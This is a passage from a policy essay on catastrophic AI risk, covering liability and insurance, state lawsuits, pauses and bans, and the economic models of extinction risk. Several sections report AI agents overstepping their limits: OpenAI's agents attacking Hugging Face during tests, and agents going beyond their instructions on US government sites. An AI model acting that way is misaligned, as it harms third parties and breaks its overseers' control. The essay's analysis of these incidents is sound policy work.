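The US government passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would cover a nuclear reactor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the act made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private with public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. The act also caps what operators can owe at the maximum amount of insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) puts the cap at $560 million from 1959 to 1982.

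Several European countries share the cost in a similar way under the Paris Convention. Private insurance covers at least €700 million, national governments at least another €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million more. These minimums total €1.5 billion, which is large for an industrial accident but tiny compared with a $1 trillion catastrophe.

The nuclear system has produced an insurer that works much like a regulator. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results. Trout proposes a similar system for AI in his 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Frontier developers would have limited and strict liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer,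 so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy instead of also covering suppliers and customers.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI, mainly because it caps liability. In the earlier example, the precaution was worth $0.5 billion to a developer with $100 billion. If the law capped the developer's liability at $20 billion, the precaution would be worth only $0.1 billion to it. The cap makes insurance affordable but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Trout replies that a high enough cap should weaken it only slightly, since beyond a certain level of damages companies probably wouldn't take more care anyway.

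Weil's other objection is that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so detailed rules can make up for the weaker incentive. No such rules exist for AI. He also thinks the rules for nuclear plants became so strict that they almost entirely stifled the industry. Either way, nuclear power is a poor example for anyone who hopes insurance will make advance rules unnecessary, because American reactors have had both.

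A public backstop can recover its costs instead of subsidising the industry. Carpenter describes how the federal terrorism insurance programme pays most of the losses above a threshold, then recovers much or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums, unless the losses are too large. But these surcharges fall on commercial policyholders in general, so a careless company would pay little more than a careful one.

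### What insurers and lawmakers are doing

Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they were still spreading. But a request doesn't always mean that cover disappears. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately, according to *The coverage gap*.

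The exclusions have little effect on cover for catastrophes, because existing policies already provided hardly any. Trout says these policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance didn't even cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact reports that OpenAI has also had trouble buying enough cover for the lawsuits it might face, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

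New companies such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer now offer AI insurance or help insurers price it. They could make ordinary failures easier to insure, but the largest risks would probably still need a mutual or a government backstop. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help create a working market, and one of his four proposals is a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. He worries mainly that businesses without cover will adopt AI more slowly, so he values insurance at least partly as a way to speed AI up.

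Lawmakers have done less than insurers. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but in 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European directive on defective products, revised in 2024, covers software, including AI. In the United States, a 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models, while one in California would have given developers with an approved safety certificate a defence in court.

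### California's suit against OpenAI

American states have few new AI statutes, so they are suing under existing ones. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a June 2026 suit in which Florida treats ChatGPT as a defective product. That suit and those of several other states concern harm to users, including children. California's November 16 suit over the Hugging Face attack is more relevant to catastrophes because nobody died and the state argues that far worse could follow.

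Attorney General Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance because its practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

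The attack resembles the near misses that Weil wants courts to punish, but California isn't asking for the damages he proposes. The profits OpenAI would surrender depend on what it earned from its risky practices, which may be much more or much less than the expected harm. The request for a court order could matter more. If a judge told OpenAI to monitor every test, that would be a safety rule for one company, written after its first serious accident and without an agency's technical staff. The order wouldn't bind OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI's point about other laboratories would support general rules.

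The suit also shows how slowly courts act. As of early December, more than four months after the attack, no court had ruled on the claims. Frontier developers may release several new models before a final judgment.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

After human extinction there would be no court, no insurer and nobody to compensate. Liability can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, through what developers do to avoid smaller accidents or lower their premiums. Trout expects this to help to the extent that smaller catastrophes and extinction share causes. Better isolation of AI systems, for example, could prevent both a hospital hack and a permanent loss of control. But a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would prevent lawsuits without making extinction less likely.

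A government could also charge for the risk of extinction in advance. Trout suggests that it act as insurer of last resort and collect premiums even for disasters after which it could never pay a claim. The premiums would work as a tax on danger and could fund safety research. But to set them, someone would have to calculate the probability of extinction, and the catastrophe exception is meant for cases where nobody can calculate it.

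### The five tests

Liability and insurance can reduce the risk of accidents that victims can trace and developers can pay for, but their effect on the largest catastrophes is weak and nobody has measured it. They help developers find cheaper precautions, because developers can choose any that work. But where a developer can't pay for the harm, a direct requirement to isolate and monitor dangerous models is more reliable. Society loses little if damages and premiums roughly match the harm, but useful models might never appear if juries greatly overestimate the risk or if compulsory insurance is impossible to buy. Neither tool is likely to cause a catastrophe unless large penalties lead developers to hide near misses or a low liability cap makes them reckless. Legislatures can amend liability rules, but a cap may be hard to remove once an industry depends on it. The Price-Anderson Act, which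 Congress passed in 1957 to help the young nuclear industry, is still in force.

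## When, if ever, does the exception justify a pause or a ban?

Developers can keep training new models while courts and insurers work out who pays for the last accident. A pause stops that training, but it stops safe work along with dangerous work, so how much harm it does depends on who has to stop and for how long.

| Proposal | Who stops | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | One developer, after a failed safety test or an accident | The developer's own judgment | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
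| Evidence-triggered pause | Every developer in an agreement, when evidence they defined in advance appears | Agreed tests or a deadline | None in force |
| National moratorium | Every developer in one country | A new law or an expiry date | The Sanders-Casar bill |
| International ban | Every developer in the countries that join | Agreement that it is safe to continue | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty |

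### From a two-week pause to a treaty

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company used the pause to strengthen its research systems and monitoring, then tried smaller runs while its largest stayed on hold. It prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems, which reduced the delay to research that could justify restarting.

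OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that over the summer some of the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

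A company can also stop promising to pause. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a statement that The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that stops alone may just lose its lead to a competitor, so such promises are hardest to keep when the race is close.

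In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei thought swarms of AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei also wanted independent auditors and global rules, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that AI should progress more slowly. A pause triggered by evidence would also require them to agree on which test result obliges everyone to stop, who runs the test and what allows them to restart.

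Other people have asked for a halt without waiting for a test result. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Druzin and colleagues note that no pause followed. The Sanders-Casar bill of September 2026 would impose a pause in the United States with no end date.

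In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure agreement.

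The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be fatal, answers more of these questions in a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence and forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the European threshold, so nobody could train another model on the scale of today's best, but people could keep using existing ones.

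### The case for a halt

A government that pauses AI for a year can resume afterwards, but nobody can correct the mistake if AI causes human extinction. A pause therefore has option value. Druzin and colleagues recall that small island states made a similar argument in the 1991 climate negotiations. Their representative said they could not wait for conclusive evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

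Opponents answer that delay is irreversible too, for the people who die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, and superintelligence might prevent many of them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But unlike a surgeon, who can ask the one patient at risk for consent, a developer risks everyone's life, and most people have not been asked.

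Competition may also leave too little time for safety research. If two companies would both like to spend six more months on safety, but whichever waits alone will lose its customers to the other, both will carry on even though they would prefer that everyone stopped. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which limits how long it can wait alone. A binding agreement would remove this problem, but critics can still question how much researchers would learn during the pause. If the most useful evidence comes from models that don't exist yet, a pause that starts too early achieves little.

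The third argument concerns the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues think regulators should not let developers sell an AI product until its possible harmful effects, including any threat of extinction, are fully understood. They cite a 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea to report scientific studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. They also cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who reasoned in a case about French nuclear tests that whoever creates a danger often holds most of the information about it.

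International law mostly does not go this far. Weeramantry was dissenting. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the court held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal still lacks enough international support.

Weeramantry's reasoning is still a good argument for making developers produce evidence, since they know more about their models than anyone else. But it doesn't justify the standard that Druzin and colleagues propose. No developer could meet that standard, because nobody fully understands any large AI model, so a rule about sales would become an indefinite ban. Such a ban would be the strong version of the precautionary principle, which the catastrophe exception was supposed to avoid. A more reasonable rule would require developers to show that they can control specific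 dangers, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. The rule would also have to apply before testing and training, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI selling anything.

### The case against a halt

Critics of a halt object that it would delay AI's benefits. They also think it could make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom lists over a dozen ways this might happen.

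If the United States stopped alone, development might move elsewhere, and the lead could pass to countries or companies that take fewer precautions. For example, if a moratorium lowered the risk from American models by 0.3 percentage points but raised the risk from foreign ones by 0.25, the net reduction would be only 0.05 points, a sixth of what its supporters expected. Supporters can reply that a moratorium in the leading country also slows its followers, who learn from its models and sometimes train their own on the outputs, though how much it slows them is unknown. A national moratorium might also exempt military projects, which would move work from companies to secret programmes that face less public scrutiny.

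Progress may also be faster after the pause. If a law stops large training runs but engineers keep improving chips and methods, they build up what researchers call an overhang. For example, if the same money buys four times as much effective computing power each year, developers who resume after two years can train a model with 16 times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, they would have released several models in those two years, and society could have learned from their failures. A government could reduce the overhang by letting developers resume in small steps. It could also restrict chips and research, as the draft treaty would, but that means controlling far more people.

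Enforcing a ban might concentrate power. Governments might need to inspect data centres, trace chips and supervise researchers everywhere for decades to prevent secret training. Bostrom fears that such a system could become totalitarian. Advocates of a ban can answer that superintelligence would also concentrate power, in whichever company or government controlled it. They can also propose limiting inspections to large data centres, at least while dangerous training requires thousands of chips.

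Finally, a temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, always for a good reason. An expiry date would help if the halt covered only one country, because legislators would have to vote again to extend it. Under a worldwide ban, no country would still be developing frontier AI, so people couldn't look abroad to see what benefits they were missing.

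### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist whose calculation of safety spending appeared earlier, first studied whether to stop AI altogether. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) he assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

risk × value of life ≤ growth

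Here the value of life is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans it is about $250,000 / $40,000, or roughly 6. A 1% risk of death in the first year of AI is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6). AI adds 10%, so people should use it. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. They should stop when the value of life reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

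How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People then keep using AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. If each year of AI instead carries a 2 percent risk, the risk in the first year is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and they should never start.

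In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting, and also lets AI lower ordinary mortality. In one scenario, the annual death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
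| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better than the average American's today. People who already live well should therefore accept little risk of extinction to get it. But an extra year of healthy life doesn't lose value the way an extra car does, and it directly offsets the years people might lose through extinction. The case for a pause or a ban therefore depends largely on whether AI will mainly make people richer or also lengthen their lives.

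Economists usually assume a risk aversion above 1, so the lower rows are more relevant. Jones notes that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. His model treats the two as equally bad, so anyone who considers the chance of extinction worse should accept less risk than the table shows as acceptable.

These figures are limits for choosing between using AI and never using it. They don't determine whether to wait a year, because a pause postpones most of AI's benefits without giving them up. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until researchers have made AI safer. Tom Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses, then found an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

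### Bostrom on when to launch

In analysing when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and assumes that successful superintelligence would end ageing. People with an average of 40 years left would then live about another 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them a longer life on average if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. This limit depends on the assumption about ageing, and falls to 33 percent if superintelligence would add only 20 years.

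The more useful model allows people to wait while researchers reduce the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In this formula m₀ is the yearly chance of dying today, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The rate at which safety research reduces the risk is r. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19 percent. From Bostrom's formula, the best waiting times are:

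| Initial risk | 1% of the risk removed per year | 10% removed per year | 50% removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting makes little sense if research is so slow that the danger hardly changes. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The wait is longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. Valuing later years of life less also lengthens the wait. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a wait of 9.4 years becomes about 11.

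Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest after developers have built a superintelligent system but just before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In most of these scenarios, the best pause comes at that stage and lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that developers can safely contain the system while they study it. After the incidents of 2026, that is a lot to assume, and a pause might have to come before the last stages of training.

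Testing makes a fixed date unnecessary. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass four such tests in a row less than twice in a thousand attempts, while one with a 10 percent risk would pass all four about two times in three. The tests would therefore catch a very dangerous system but could easily miss one whose risk most people would still find intolerable. Even so, developers who respond to the results do better than developers who choose a date in advance. This is a good argument for pauses triggered by evidence, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

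In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Some of the paper's results fit that description, because in several scenarios the best choice is to develop superintelligence sooner than companies otherwise would. Bostrom replies in the paper that his models don't by themselves support any policy. In a comment that appears to be his, in an online discussion of the paper, he also says that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

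Better medicine could also change Bostrom's results. If ordinary research were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, people could wait much longer for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive when it arrived. In Bostrom's example, fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now.

### What would a one-year delay have to achieve?

The break-even formula can be applied to a pause without assuming that AI ends ageing. Suppose a pause delays frontier AI in the United States by a year and costs $300 billion in lost output, about 1 percent of GDP. The pause breaks even if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 0.009 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.991 percent.

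Lost medical progress could do far more harm than lost output. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 306,000 more deaths, or 0.09 percent of the population. The pause must then lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost through the delay, or by about 0.1 percentage points to make up for the lost output as well.

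| What counts | Required risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lost output only | 0.009 |
| Lost output and 306,000 deaths | 0.1 |
| The same, measured in life-years | 0.03 |
| The same deaths and output, plus one future generation | 0.05 |
| AI would have prevented nearly all deaths | 0.9 |

The third row is based on the assumption that the people AI saved would live another ten years, since most people who die are old. The average American has about 40 years left, so extinction takes four times as many years per person as an ordinary death. If AI also made the old young again, as Bostrom hopes, either kind of death would take centuries from each person, and this difference would disappear.

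Counting future generations usually favours waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing but a short delay would not. Counting one future generation as large as the present one halves the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a pause, and counting nine cuts it to a tenth. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

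Jones found an exception when he gave the future more weight and assumed AI would lower mortality. The acceptable risk rose to about 91 percent, because everyone born later would also live longer. That figure depends on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Both results compare using AI with never using it, so they count against a permanent ban more than against a pause.

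Whether a one-year pause could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points depends on how large the risk is and what researchers do with the time. If the risk is 1 percent, they would have to remove a tenth of it, which is the middle rate in the table of waiting times. If it is 10 percent, they would have to remove only a hundredth. If it is 1 in 10,000, a one-year pause can't meet the threshold, because the entire risk is only 0.01 points. At the same yearly cost, a ten-year ban would have to lower the risk by about 1 point, though its real cost would probably be higher because AI's benefits would grow in the meantime.

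A two-week pause by every American developer would break even at about 0.004 points, and a pause by one company at much less, because customers could still use other companies' models. OpenAI's pauses therefore had to prevent very little harm to be worthwhile. The figures for longer pauses are much less certain. A year's pause would delay every later benefit by a year, including medical benefits that may already take years to arrive because new drugs still need clinical trials.

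### Could countries verify a halt, and would they agree to one?

Governments could already partly verify a pause or ban. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, so inspectors can find the largest sites and see whether they are idle. They would find it harder to tell whether a busy data centre is serving customers or training a forbidden model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think these methods could eventually work together, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology.

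A short pause is much easier to verify than a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if they were evenly matched in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, perhaps with inspectors in each other's biggest AI centres. Under a long ban, better methods would let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips. If the number needed fell by three quarters each year, a run that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years and about 60 in four. Inspectors would then have to find small data centres as well as watch the large ones.

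The United States and China are discussing AI safety, but not a halt. Condon reports that in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Axios reported at the time that they also planned a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

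They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Guardrails could eventually include a test that triggers a pause, but neither government has proposed such a test.

Britain's plan is similarly modest. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A pause triggered by evidence would need the incident disclosures and independent checks, but the agreement wouldn't oblige anyone to stop.

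The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues cite, requires each country to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because the clause leaves the decision to each country and concerns particular uses of AI, it provides little basis for stopping the training of frontier models.

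### The five tests

| Test | Company pause | Evidence-triggered pause | National moratorium | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce the risk? | Yes, if the company repairs a known fault | Yes, if the tests detect the danger | Uncertain, because work can move abroad | Potentially the most, if countries comply |
| Is there no cheaper means? | Passes until the fault is repaired | Passes when safeguards have failed | Fails while narrower rules could work | Fails while shorter agreements could work |
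| Is the loss acceptable? | Yes | Yes, with a deadline | Only if short | Not if permanent |
| Does it avoid new catastrophic risks? | Mostly | Mostly, if the leading countries take part | Doubtful | Doubtful, because of cheating and concentrated power |
| Can people reverse it? | Easily | Yes, if it expires | Yes, with an expiry date | Only with difficulty |

The exception clearly justifies a pause by the developer after a serious failure, because the developer knows what it has to repair and loses little by waiting. But the developer also decides when to stop and restart, so a law requiring a pause after certain failures would be more reliable than the developer's promise.

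The exception justifies a pause triggered by evidence of danger if the terms are definite. The parties would have to specify what evidence triggers the pause, limit the first halt to a few months, and let outside experts judge whether the danger has passed. Such a pause would be most valuable when a company that stopped alone would fall too far behind its competitors. The developers close enough to take the lead would have to join, but not every country would.

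A national moratorium does not currently qualify for the exception. Its benefit depends on what foreign developers do, and the open-ended version in the Sanders-Casar bill has no limit on its cost. A short moratorium could qualify if American developers had a clear lead and tests had revealed a danger they couldn't contain.

The exception doesn't justify a permanent international ban, because such a ban would give up too much to meet Sunstein's conditions for maximin, and because nobody has shown that governments could enforce it for decades without creating new dangers. A temporary ban on superintelligence is easier to justify. It would require strong evidence that the risk is high and that safeguards can't reduce it fast enough, a working inspection system, and a date on which the ban lapses unless governments renew it.

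## How do the measures compare, and in what order should they be used?

Governments can combine all four families of measures, so they have to decide which to use first. Starting with the mildest may leave them without stronger measures when the danger arrives, but they may give up a great deal under the strictest before learning that a test would have been enough.

### What a panel of experts thought in 2025

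In the study by Romanosky and colleagues, published in March 2026, RAND asked 24 experts based in the United States to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts considered how desirable and how feasible each category was as a way of getting developers to reduce catastrophic risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see how the rest of the group answered between rounds. The three rounds took place in January and February 2025.

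The experts found most categories uncertain on both counts, and by the end they were more doubtful about feasibility than at the start. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors lowest. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so RAND suggests concentrating on measures that don't need federal action.

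A ranking like this combines two judgments, because a measure can do badly if it wouldn't work or if no legislature would pass it. Only the first is a reason to think that the catastrophe exception doesn't justify the measure. The difference matters for independent audits before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. These audits, incident reporting and risk assessments stood out, each winning the agreement of more than 60 percent of the experts in all four areas of risk. That survey asked whether audits would be effective and technically feasible, while RAND's panel judged laws that would make them compulsory, so an audit can be a good idea even if Congress probably won't require it.

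RAND's panel had 24 participants, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the order of closely ranked categories. The experts also answered around the time President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, when it was natural to expect little from the federal government. Their forecast has held up fairly well, since states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens.

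But the panel couldn't have known that about a year and a half later, OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face during tests in which OpenAI didn't use some of its own safeguards. The incident weakens the case for relying on voluntary standards.

A later Delphi study was much larger but covered mainly risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. Their estimates make the choice of measures more urgent, but don't show which measures work.

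### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value gives governments a way to order measures without relying on a vote. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the idea in 1974 with the example of a redwood forest that a government could preserve or open to loggers. A government that preserves the forest can still allow logging later, but it can't reverse its decision once the forest is cleared. They concluded that a government unsure of the forest's worth should count the loss of that choice as a cost of logging.

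Suppose the timber is worth $100 million. The standing forest will turn out to be worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and the government will know which in five years. The standing forest is worth $90 million on average, so if the government had to make a final decision now, it should sell the timber. If it waits, it can log in the first case and preserve the forest in the second, for an average of $130 million. That is $30 million more than selling now, so waiting is worthwhile if lost interest and other costs of delay come to less than that. If the government wouldn't learn anything in those five years, waiting would be worth nothing.

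Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* has a principle for catastrophes and a second one based on this example. Under the second, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who are unsure when or whether an irreversible loss will happen should be willing to pay something to stay flexible until they know more.

He also warns that precautions can be irreversible. Companies that are made to replace their power plants can't get the money back, just as a country can't quickly undo the warming from its emissions. In the forest example, if the government had to pay the loggers $40 million in compensation in order to wait, waiting would be worth $90 million, less than selling the timber today.

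Regulating AI also creates sunk costs. Developers spend money on compliance, officials build an agency around one method, and companies that have obtained a licence may defend the system that keeps out competitors. Laws can also outlast the technology they were written for. The Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping, became mostly obsolete almost at once because people began using personal computers instead.

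Option value therefore favours measures that produce information and are easy to undo. It also supports particular caution about publishing the weights of a model that might be dangerous, because a developer that waits three months can still publish them, but nobody can recall them once they are published.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this reasoning into a strategy for governing AI. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly becoming able to regulate well if they have to. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

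1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with that much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

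A skeptic who accepts the catastrophe exception for AI will readily grant the second assumption, which is close to the reason for having the exception. The fourth assumption matters most for the order of measures, because it means that waiting to regulate and waiting to prepare are different decisions.

Most of the policies give officials better information. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish what they can safely reveal and report sensitive details to the federal government, since states generally can't store or use such details securely. The burden can be tiny, as with a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, which would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add outside audits, which did badly with RAND's panel.

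They would also protect whistleblowers more widely. California's frontier AI law gives special protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company had broken no law. This matters because few laws forbid dangerous AI releases. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released, without warning, a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

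Governments need experts to test models. Winter and Bullock propose writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, increasing its funding, and creating a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. For model weight security, they prefer detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts.

They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. The $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the world's best reasoning models. An agency could have changed the definition much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill.

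### How much is readiness worth?

Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort or political capital that governments should put into readiness. They think even a 5 percent chance that a policy has some positive effect would justify the investment many times over.

That claim is too strong, because the size of the effect matters as well as its probability. To break even, a $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of working would have to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American by about 6 in a million if it succeeded. A $100 billion programme with the same chance would have to lower the risk by about 600 in a million. Governments must also consider spending the money on protection against pandemics or nuclear war, given Sunstein's point about competing hazards.

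But the policies are cheap enough that the case for them doesn't depend on the claim. Britain spends about $100 million a year on its AI Security Institute, roughly ten times what the United States spends on its counterpart. An American budget ten times Britain's, or $1 billion a year, would break even if it lowered the yearly risk by 3 in 10 million.

Winter and Bullock are much less willing to support restrictions. They call the argument for precaution against catastrophes "theoretically sound", but doubt that it has clear implications for AI. They share the worry that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and add that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. These are good reasons to be wary of a moratorium, but weak objections to requiring developers to isolate a model while they test how well it can hack, because that requirement neither sends much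 research abroad nor gives up many of AI's benefits.

LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) concedes that some safety measures slow innovation, so governments still have to decide when such a measure is justified. In at least one area, they can decide now. The attack on Hugging Face, three months after the essay came out, gave them enough information to require isolation and monitoring during dangerous tests.

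### Will preparation lead to action?

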